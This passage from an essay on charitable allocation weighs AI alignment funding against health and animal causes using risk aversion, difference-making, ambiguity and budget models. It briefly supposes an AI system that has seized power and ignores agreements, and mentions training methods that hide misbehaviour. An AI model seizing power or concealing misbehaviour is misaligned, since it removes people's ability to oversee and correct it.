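Buchak then compares three charitable programmes with equal expected value. A "steady increase" makes life a little better almost whatever happens. "Existential insurance" lowers the small chance of something terrible, such as nuclear war. An "existential lottery" raises the small chance of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies. A risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first, the steady increase second and the lottery last. Work on AI safety looks like insurance, so risk aversion seems to favour it.

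However, Buchak's terrible event is unlikely, whereas Omar thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance. For someone even more pessimistic, alignment research is closer to a lottery ticket, since it slightly raises the chance of an unexpectedly good outcome. The next table applies Buchak's method to a simple case with two outcomes, survival and catastrophe. It shows the factor that multiplies each grant's expected value if the donor squares the probabilities.

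| Overall chance of survival | Alignment research | Benefits decades later | Benefits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

If P is the chance of survival, the multiplier for alignment research is 2P, the derivative of P². The multiplier for delayed benefits is P, because they improve only the better of the two outcomes.

Aversion to bad outcomes therefore raises AI safety's share of the budget if survival is likely, and lowers it if survival is unlikely. It doesn't change Omar's choice between alignment research and immediate benefits. If he were more cautious and cubed the probabilities, the multiplier for alignment research would be 0.75 at even odds, so he would lean toward immediate benefits.

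Omar fears a catastrophe, and averting one is just as valuable in the middle world as in the hard one. Of his 50% chance of catastrophe, 29.4 percentage points come from the hard world, 20 from the middle and 0.6 from the easy one. He might object that the hard world is the worst and that alignment research does little there, but the grant's total effect of 0.11 points already includes that weakness, so he shouldn't count it again. If he still wanted to improve the hard world in particular, he would do better to fund the campaign for a halt, which added 0.78 points to the chance of survival there, compared with 0.02 for alignment research.

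Extinction may not be the worst outcome, though. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that a long future might contain vast misery, and that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, nine in ten surviving futures are worth 100, and the tenth is worth −500. Survival is then worth 40 on average, so each extra percentage point of survival adds 0.4 units of expected value. But at even odds of survival, someone who squares the probability of getting each outcome or a better one would count that extra point as a loss of 0.14 units.

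In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it*, Pettigrew argues that risk-averse decision theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that the argument's ethical assumptions are flawed, but remains agnostic himself. For a safety funder, the example mainly shows that the effect of risk aversion depends on which outcome the funder considers worst.

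Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity*, rejects risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare, and thinks donors should maximise expected welfare. If he is right, aversion to bad outcomes gives Omar no reason to depart from the expected values in the payoff table. Buchak leaves open whether donors should adopt their own attitude to risk, that of the people they help, or some objectively correct one, but she expects many of these answers to support caution because most people are somewhat risk-averse.

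### Wanting to have made a difference

Omar's alignment grant adds 0.11 percentage points to the chance of survival, so it has about a 1 in 900 chance of averting a catastrophe. Even if he knew he was in the middle world, the chance would be only 1 in 400. Paying for pain relief is almost certain to help somebody. If he wants to be confident of having done some good, he should spend at least part of his money on immediate benefits. Delayed benefits would give him less confidence, because they have only an even chance of arriving.

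Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this desire conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They imagine Mustafa choosing between two health charities, each of which he thinks has a 50% chance of doing no net good. Splitting his money may cut the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%, so he might prefer to split it even though he considers one charity slightly better. This reduces the risk to his own contribution, but not necessarily the risk to the world.

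A coin toss shows how the two can differ. If nobody acts, the world's value will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails.

| Choice | World's value on heads | World's value on tails | Difference made on heads | Difference made on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
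| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

With A, the world's value is equally likely to be 10 or 20. With B, it is equally likely to be 10 or 20 + x, where x is positive. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given value, and more likely to reach some, so it "stochastically dominates" A. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B has an even chance of making none. Someone who is risk-averse about their own contribution will therefore choose A if x is small enough. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the difference they make, they will choose A whenever x is below 20.

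The result can be worse for everyone when several people have this motive. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. If the harm is small enough, each prefers the safe project, so together they save four lives and cause the harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four lives without doing any harm.

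Funders of alignment research could make the same mistake. Suppose exactly one of two rival approaches will work, and two funders each support a different one. Each funder has an even chance of achieving nothing, but together they are certain to support the right approach. If both choose a safer but slightly less valuable project instead, the world is worse off. Real approaches are less neatly opposed and may all fail in a hard world, so backing different ones removes less of the risk.

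Benevolent people can also fail for other reasons, as when two friends miss each other for lunch because each guesses wrongly where the other will go. Greaves and colleagues reply that the friends fail because of false beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo fail because of what they want. Greaves and colleagues prove that people who share the same probabilities and maximise the same expected value always have at least one stable combination of choices that no other combination is certain to beat.

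One way to defend the motive is to apply it to a group. If Rio and Renzo want to be confident of what they achieve together, they will both choose the risky project. Greaves and colleagues accept this but ask why the group should include only those two people. If it includes everyone, the motive reverts to ordinary benevolence.

If a group of funders doubled total alignment effort, the S-shaped curve implies that Omar's overall probability that humanity survives would rise by about 7.5 percentage points, nearly 70 times what his own grant adds. So he has much less reason to abandon alignment if he wants the group to make a difference than if he wants to make one himself. But there would still be a more than 90% chance that the group made no difference to whether humanity survives.

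Another defence is that people usually know more about what their own grant will do than about how good the world will be overall, so being cautious about their own contribution might be a useful rule of thumb. The rule fails in the coin example because option B helps exactly when the world would otherwise go badly. If the world's value without anyone's help were the same on heads and tails, B would not dominate A. Alignment research resembles option B because it averts a catastrophe only if one would otherwise have happened. The rule doesn't account for this, so the defence is weak for alignment research.

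*Better difference-making views* considers a more practical defence of taking special care not to cause harm, which is that people who do so may do better because others underestimate the value of cooperation and social norms. Its author doesn't think this shows that the attitude is morally right. But it is a good reason for a funder to be careful with projects that could backfire, such as training methods that hide misbehaviour.

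Donors may also hedge because they want their lives to be meaningful and feel that money which changed nothing doesn't contribute to that. Greaves and colleagues think this motive makes little sense for people who hope to find meaning through benevolence, since they would be acting against benevolence to get it. They call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". The desire for meaning may still matter to someone giving their own money, but it is a poor reason for a professional grantmaker to hedge with somebody else's.

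### Fear that the probabilities are wrong

Omar's probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% are guesses, and he might worry that the middle world is much less likely than he thinks. The table shows how two other sets would change the value of his three grants.

| Easy, middle and hard | Overall chance of survival | Alignment research | Benefits decades later | Benefits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
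| 60%, 20%, 20% | 69% | 59 | 138 | 100 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 31% | 59 | 62 | 100 |

Both alternatives lower the alignment grant's effect from 0.112 to 0.066 percentage points, a fall of 41%. The fall is the same because the grant does equally little in the easy and hard worlds, so only the probability of the middle world matters. Each ten percentage points of that probability are worth about 21 units.

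Doubt about the probabilities is not by itself a reason to hedge. If Omar thinks the three rows are equally likely to be right, he should compare the grants by their average values, which are about 73 units for alignment research and still 100 for the other two grants.

Omar would have a reason to hedge if he were averse to ambiguity, preferring known chances to unknown ones. One rule that Buchak describes values a grant by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values across all the probabilities a person takes seriously. If Omar puts three-quarters of the weight on the lowest value, alignment research is worth 69 units, delayed benefits 81 and immediate benefits 100. Splitting his money between alignment research and delayed benefits is worth only 70, because both do badly if the hard world is more likely than he thinks.

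Buchak shows that spreading money helps an ambiguity-averse donor only if the probabilities constrain each other, so that one grant looks good when the other looks bad. Delayed benefits and a campaign for a halt fit this description. If the earlier campaign grant is also worth 100 units with Omar's original probabilities, it is worth 36 when the easy world has a 60% chance and 164 when the hard world does. An equal split between this campaign and delayed benefits is worth at least 87 units in all three rows, whereas the campaign alone could be worth as little as 36 and delayed benefits alone as little as 62. The split protects Omar against misjudging how hard alignment is, and half of the money still goes to AI safety.

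Greaves and colleagues would ask whether Omar dislikes ambiguity about the difference he makes or about what happens to the world. If he wants to be surer of his own contribution, immediate benefits are attractive. But an alignment grant doesn't make the world's future more ambiguous. The chance of survival is 69% in one of the two alternative rows and 31% in the other, and the grant adds 0.066 points to each. The campaign for a halt would narrow the gap between the rows, because it helps more if the outlook is bad. Greaves and colleagues also show that people who dislike ambiguity about their own contributions can together produce a worse result, as Rio and Renzo do.

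Omar might also be unsure how much the research achieves. In Buchak's example, existential insurance may lower the chance of a terrible event by somewhat more or less than the best estimate, and nobody can say how likely each possibility is. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore has a reason to prefer the steady increase. If the donor is also averse to bad outcomes, the two attitudes conflict, and the choice depends on which is stronger. When the programmes have equal expected value, only ambiguity aversion can make the steady increase better than both the insurance and the lottery. A funder who wants to move money from AI safety to a more certain cause out of "caution" should therefore check whether that caution is about bad outcomes or unknown probabilities.

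### Small donors and dominant funders

A small donor can do little to hedge the overall outcome. *The one charity theorem* explains why. If a gift is small compared with each charity's budget, every dollar does about as much expected good as the last, so the donor should give everything to the charity where a dollar does the most expected good. Uncertainty doesn't change this, because the donor can include it in the estimates of expected good. The argument can fail if the gift is large, if it takes a charity past a known funding threshold, or if the donor also values the number of charities they support.

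*On not diversifying charity* gives an example with two charities, either of which might be fraudulent. Charity A has $10 million and saves one life per $1,000, while Charity B has $5 million and saves 0.9 lives per $1,000. If a donor splits $100 evenly between them, A ends up with $10,000,050 and B with $5,000,050. If the donor gives it all to A, A ends up with $10,000,100 and B with $5,000,000. Splitting the donation makes total giving only very slightly more diversified.

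Even small donors who want to hedge everyone's combined effort should usually pick one grant. Buchak considers a risk-averse donor who has $200 for two equally promising charities and knows that other donors together will give at least $200 more to one than to the other. This donor should give all $200 to the charity that gets less. Similarly, if alignment funders mostly neglect the hard end of the difficulty range, a small donor who worries about this should give everything to work that helps there. Buchak also cites Christian Tarsney's result that when the world's value is already uncertain enough for other reasons, the grant with the higher expected value is better even for a risk-averse donor.

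Donors who reason alike could all choose the same grant. *Diversity In Giving* (2011) discusses a friend's suggestion that individuals may then need to diversify or choose at random. Suppose 1,000 donors with equal budgets would together do best by giving 70% of their money to alignment research and 30% to immediate benefits. Each could split their gift in those proportions, or each could give everything to one cause, choosing alignment research with a probability of 70%. If they choose at random, alignment research will probably receive between 67% and 73% of the money.

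A dominant funder has to think about the whole field's portfolio. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026, so it can't assume that others will cover the worlds it neglects. If it concentrates on methods for the easier part of the middle band, the harder part may get very little money. Buchak notes that risk-averse donors need to diversify when their combined giving is large enough to outweigh the uncertainty already in the world.

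But a funder can dominate AI safety and still have little effect on how risky the world is overall. If Coefficient moved a tenth of its safety money to work with immediate benefits, many people might be better off, but humanity's prospects would be almost as uncertain as before. Diminishing returns are therefore a better reason than hedging for a funder of this size to spread its money across several causes. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion would be at most about 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million, partly because a donor who has to find hundreds of good projects can't examine each one as carefully. On that estimate, the average dollar of the billion does at most 30–50% as much good as the average dollar of the million.

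## Whether the argument moves money toward or away from other causes

Diminishing returns give a large funder a reason to support several causes, but they don't determine how much each one should get. The funder has to compare AI safety with the alternatives to decide that, and a figure that worked well for choosing between alignment projects can be badly misleading in that comparison.

In Omar's middle world, a grant that raises alignment effort by 1% adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 0.112 averaged over all three of his worlds. If he uses the first figure, he overstates the grant's value about 2.2 times. This doesn't affect his comparison of two alignment grants that work only in the middle world, because he overstates both equally. But it makes either grant look too good next to pain relief, which does as much good in the other worlds as in the middle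 one.

Suppose the alignment grant does 100 units of good overall and 224 in the middle world, while a grant for pain relief does 150. Omar would compare 224 with 150 and choose alignment, so he would do 100 units of good overall instead of 150. Comparing both causes in the middle world wouldn't fix this, because pain relief still does 150 units there.

He can mostly fix it by multiplying the middle-world figure by the probability of that world, which gives 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.100 points, about 10% too low. This doesn't work for Ines, who gives the middle world no probability. The middle-world figure is 13 times too high for her, but multiplying it by zero leaves out the grant's small effect in the easy and hard worlds. She has to add up the grant's effects across all her worlds, weighting each by its probability.

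### The break-even rule

AI safety is the better use of the next dollar as long as

(gain in the chance of survival) × (value of survival) > good the dollar would do elsewhere

The value of survival is the difference in value between a future in which humanity avoids the catastrophe and one in which it doesn't. For each future, the funder calculates the value in every world, weights those values by probability, and adds them up.

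The rule can be applied roughly by counting lives. Berger and Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cite an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its top charities each prevent a death for around $5,000. At that price, $100 million prevents 20,000 deaths. If others will spend $10 billion on alignment before the deadline, $100 million raises total effort by 1%. With Omar's gain of 0.112 points, the two uses break even if survival is worth about 18 million lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the alignment grant saves about 8.9 million lives in expectation, some 450 times as many as the health charities would.

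The lead is so large that Omar would favour alignment whether he uses 0.25 or 0.112. Even Ines would favour it by a factor of nearly 80. An error by a factor of 2.2 can change the choice only when the two causes are within a factor of 2.2 of each other. But the $10 billion and the slope that translates effort into survival are both invented, and either could be wrong by far more than a factor of 2.2.

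People also disagree about the value of survival. Counting everyone who might live in the distant future makes it so large that almost any increase in the chance of survival outweighs what other causes offer, and the probability of the middle world hardly matters. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't accept it as a guide. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A donor who applies the standard they propose for governments will find the comparison with other causes closer, and will have more use for accurate probabilities.

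The good that money does for other causes also depends on how AI turns out. Suppose any catastrophe would come in ten years. A child saved from malaria this year might live 60 more years without the catastrophe, but only ten with it. The table shows how much of each benefit Omar should expect to remain, compared with a future in which no catastrophe is possible.

| Benefit | Easy world | Middle world | Hard world | All worlds |
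|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief this year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Saving a young child this year | 98% | 58% | 18% | 58% |
| Schooling that pays off after ten years | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |

Someone who becomes more pessimistic about alignment has a reason to shift their global health giving toward programs that bring benefits soon, whether or not they also give to AI safety.

Delayed benefits can also lose value if AI goes well. Deworming, for example, is supposed to help children mainly by raising their earnings as adults, and those earnings may matter less in an economy that AI has transformed. GiveWell has discounted later benefits at 4% a year, partly because events may upend the world before those benefits arrive. At 7%, its deworming charities would look about 45% less cost-effective. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to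 $1 Billion* (2026) says that transformative AI could make the world "massively richer" if people navigate it safely, and so reduce the need for global health giving later. That lowers the value of saving money for future giving, but not the value of saving a child now, who would live to enjoy the richer world.

### Four starting points

The four steps can move money toward AI safety or away from it, depending on what the funder thought before hearing them. The next table lists funders who start with different views but all end up with Omar's probabilities. The estimates are how many percentage points a grant equal to 1% of the original alignment effort adds to the chance of survival. The last column gives the value of the other cause on the same scale.

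| Starting point | Estimate before | Estimate after | When money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work is equally useful in every world | 0.25 | 0.112 | Away from safety, if the other cause is worth 0.112 to 0.25 |
| Safety work is hopeless, or needless | 0.02 | 0.112 | Toward safety, if the other cause is worth 0.02 to 0.112 |
| The funder already weighted by worlds | 0.112 | 0.112 | Never |
| The funder already weighted by worlds, then doubled total effort | 0.112 | 0.052 | Away from safety, if the other cause is worth 0.052 to 0.112 |

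A funder who assumes that alignment work is equally useful everywhere is in effect using the middle world's figure for all three worlds. The estimate falls by 55% once it reflects that the work is less useful in the easy and hard worlds. The same cut applies if a donor uses the middle-world figure to compare AI safety with other causes, even if they have always known about the other two worlds.

People who had dismissed the field move the other way. Some were sure that companies would solve alignment unaided, and others that nobody could solve it, but both groups valued the grant at about 0.02 points. If the four steps persuade them to assign a 40% probability to the middle world, their estimate of the grant's value rises nearly sixfold. They will then think better of AI safety than they did, but if the best alternative is worth 0.15 points, they will keep giving to that instead.

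A funder who has already weighted each grant's value by the probability of each world learns nothing new from the argument. It explains which worlds the 0.112 points come from but doesn't change the total. If hearing about "worlds where we can make a difference" makes AI safety feel more urgent to such a funder, they should be suspicious of that reaction.

The last row concerns spending rather than beliefs. Once total alignment effort has doubled, the chance of survival in the middle world is 67% instead of 50%, and a grant of the same size is half as large a share of the total. The next grant therefore adds 0.052 points, less than half as much as the first. A small donor can't double total effort, but a funder that pays for much of the field can. Before such a funder leaves AI safety for another cause, it should check whether protection against misuse or preparations for a halt now do more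 good than further alignment research, since they help in worlds other than the middle one.

### Decisive worlds in other causes

As with AI safety, money for other causes can matter more in some worlds than in others. Cotton-Barratt built his model of problems of unknown difficulty partly to compare causes, and found that its terms matched the importance, neglectedness and tractability that many donors already estimated. He distinguishes handing out malaria nets, which scales up something with a roughly known return, from looking for a malaria vaccine. Extra money for the vaccine search matters most if the problem is of intermediate difficulty, because it achieves little if others will soon find a vaccine anyway and nothing if no vaccine is possible.

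So a donor could condition on the decisive world for both causes and still get the comparison wrong. If alignment's decisive world has a probability of 40% and the vaccine's has a probability of 80%, and neither grant does anything in other worlds, looking only at the decisive worlds makes alignment seem twice as good relative to the vaccine as it is.

Cotton-Barratt also includes a benefit that donors tend to overlook. If a grant leads to an earlier solution, others can stop paying for the search sooner and spend their money on something else. He suggests valuing that freed money at perhaps 80% of the donor's own if others would use it slightly less well. He thinks including this benefit rarely changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

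The value of campaigns for farm animals depends on how AI changes the economy. A company's pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens helps only while the company is in business and such eggs are still produced. According to one estimate, commitments from the campaigning group Anima International's work in Poland would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. That falls to about nine years under a schedule that allows for upheaval from AI.

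After such an upheaval, the campaign might prove unnecessary because some new technology had replaced farm animals, or futile because an AI system had seized power and no longer honoured anybody's agreements. In the worlds in between, people set lasting rules while the fate of animals is still undecided. For example, the US government buys surplus farm products. If a rule like that became permanent, it could keep farms running when nobody wanted the meat. Even a well-meant rule could do harm. Giving every creature a right to keep its genes unmodified might prevent people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain.

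Some advisers to animal charities suggest looking for ways to prevent harmful rules from becoming permanent, and heavily discounting campaigns that need more than ten years to help. They connect planning for a fairly normal future, where today's campaigns still work, with Ladish's advice to play to your outs. They also point out that a charity planning for such a future is in effect betting that powerful AI will come late or change little. They use Ladish's advice only to sort animal projects by the world each is meant for, not to rank animal welfare against AI safety.

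To see why that restraint matters, suppose a pledge would spare hens from cages for 30 years in a normal future but only ten if AI transforms food production. Someone who thinks a normal future is 50% likely should expect 20 years of benefit, and someone who thinks it is 15% likely should expect 13. An advocate who quotes 30 years in a debate with Omar therefore overstates the pledge by 1.5 times at 50% and 2.3 times at 15%. If Omar quotes his 0.25 points in reply, the two errors may roughly cancel by luck.

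Animal advocates could also respond by changing causes. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* argues that because transformative AI could arrive by around 2030, the reasonable responses include both working harder for immediate results and shifting toward "all-inclusive AI safety". That argument is about timing, so an advocate who made the shift would still have to ask how hard the AI will be to align.

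### How much a whole society should spend

Jones has made the most explicit attempt to set a budget for reducing AI risk, but in his model the alternative is ordinary consumption rather than another cause. A typical person has a fixed income, spends part of it on lowering the risk of extinction for a period of several years, and consumes the rest. The catastrophe either happens at the end of the period or never does. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar lowers the risk by just enough to be worth the consumption it displaces. This implies

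share spent / share consumed = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk that remains, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right side is 1.8%.

The effectiveness of spending is the hardest quantity to estimate. Jones expresses it as the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, which is half in his baseline. The table shows how the best budget changes as he varies one assumption at a time.

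| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove four-fifths of the risk, not half | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% | 12.5% |
| The danger comes in 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
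| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The best budget is larger when effectiveness is 50% than when it is 20% or 80%. At 20%, each dollar buys less, and at 80%, society needs fewer dollars to finish most of the job.

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. Jones's approximate test for this multiplies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the length of the period in years, and the amount that people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. A product below 1 means the first dollar isn't worth spending. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1%, and to 0.6 if a year's GDP eliminates only a tenth of the removable risk.

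These cases resemble the easy and hard ends, and they account for a third of his main simulations. Raising the maximum possible risk from 2% to 10% raises the mean best budget from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, and only 13% of runs then have a best budget of zero. But each run assumes that society knows how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it, while a government has to choose one budget without knowing either. It should compare budgets by their average results over all the runs, and the best one may not be close to the average of the best budgets from the individual runs.

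The size of the answers is also hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on a life. In the baseline, Americans would give up 15.8% of an income of about $85,000 every year for ten years, or roughly $134,000 each, to cut their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares the value of life with one year of lost consumption, although people would lose it for ten. If the cost counts every year, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's rougher calculation, which does spread the cost over the period, suggests 5–10% of income a year, before any reduction for the limited effectiveness of spending.

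Gilson (2026) quotes Jones saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could well be right if the risk is larger than 1%, or if early spending works much better than Jones assumes in his baseline. The percentages in the table are weak evidence for his claim.

A sound case for spending more on safety and less on consumption wouldn't settle whether a donor should prefer safety to malaria nets. Health charities prevent a death for about $5,000, which the same amount of American consumption rarely does. On Jones's baseline figures, the first $100 million of safety spending would lower the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that saves about 90 lives in expectation. The health charities would prevent 20,000 deaths with the same money. Even at the most favourable settings in any of his simulations, including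 an initial risk of 10%, the safety spending would save only about 12,000 lives.

Omar's grant lowered the risk 100,000 times as much as the same sum would under Jones's baseline. Neither figure comes from data on alignment research. Jones's curve is probably too pessimistic about a field this small, since it makes the first $100 million hardly more useful than $100 million spent after society has spent $100 billion. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the early money is far more useful. But a gap this large can reverse the choice between causes, and no plausible change in the probability of the middle world would have nearly as large an effect. Anyone comparing safety with malaria nets should spend most of their effort estimating how much risk a given sum removes.

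### Why funders have moved money

Coefficient Giving spends very large amounts on both AI safety and global health. It has published its reasons for several changes in the balance between them, and none of those reasons is that alignment looks intermediate in difficulty.

Open Philanthropy has never relied on a single break-even rule. It explained that judging every grant by one measure would put nearly all its money behind a single "worldview", a set of debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. The result could also depend on the choice of unit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person, and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a person on average, which is enough for cheap help to vast numbers of chickens to beat most help for people. Measured in chickens, a person has a 10% chance of being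 worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth an astronomical number, so helping people comes out far ahead.

Open Philanthropy therefore planned to divide its money into "buckets" with separate standards. It expected to give at least half to work on the long-term future and about a tenth to straightforward charity. Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* describes the two main standards that resulted. Grantmakers judge catastrophe grants mostly by how much they reduce the chance of an event that endangers billions of people, and health grants by how much health or wellbeing they add.

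Under this system, a new estimate of alignment difficulty would first change which safety projects get money. It could also change the size of the buckets, because Open Philanthropy wanted to give more to worldviews that had outstanding opportunities by their own standards. But someone would have to argue for that change separately.

The clearest shift toward catastrophic risks came in 2023. Open Philanthropy had committed $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations the year before, and cut this to $100 million a year. It also decided to aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, gives three main reasons:

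- Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by half and recovered only half of the loss, so it raised the minimum good that it required of each health dollar. Many health grants were close to that minimum, and a small rise ruled them out. The value of catastrophe grants varied more widely.
- The FTX Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to give tens of billions of dollars to the same field, had collapsed. This more than halved the money it expected others to provide. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar was then worth more than twice as much.
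- Rapid progress had convinced Berger that AI would have larger effects, and governments had become readier to act.

The collapse of the FTX fund lowered default effort (what others will spend), which the four steps also depend on. But that drop makes the next dollar more valuable at any level of alignment difficulty. Berger's point about governments concerns the chance of passing laws, and he doesn't estimate how hard alignment is.

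Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) comes closer to the middle-band argument. Its giving for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after staff concluded that more capable AI systems had made experimental safety work more tractable. The field, previously short of useful research ideas, was now short of money and people, which implies that money could make more difference than before. But this explains the growth of only one programme, and the letter doesn't say that the money came from another cause. Coefficient tries to make the last dollar in each of its funds do about as much good, but admits that it still makes some zero-sum choices between worldviews. Within AI, it funds a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make things go well.

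AI safety and global health both gained funding in 2026. Coefficient's AI safety commitments were on course to pass $1 billion for the year, and it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. Coefficient increased its GiveWell funding both times mainly because it expected its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, and other donors to give much more in the coming years. It wanted to fill gaps while saving a life was still relatively cheap, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money.

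Coefficient Giving lists advances in AI as a secondary reason to spend health money sooner. If safe AI would make people richer and reduce the need for aid, a fixed health budget does more good when spent earlier. This changes the timing of health grants but doesn't move money to or from AI safety.

Funding for the two causes is also becoming linked, because much of the new money comes from AI. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient has promised the charity part of what it may earn from those investments. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt safety funders, many of whom are heavily exposed to it. One person he consulted suggested that this might not matter much, since safety money would be worth much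 less in that world. Malaria nets would still be as valuable as ever, so a donor who supports both causes might do best to hold AI shares for the safety budget and pay for the nets from steadier assets.
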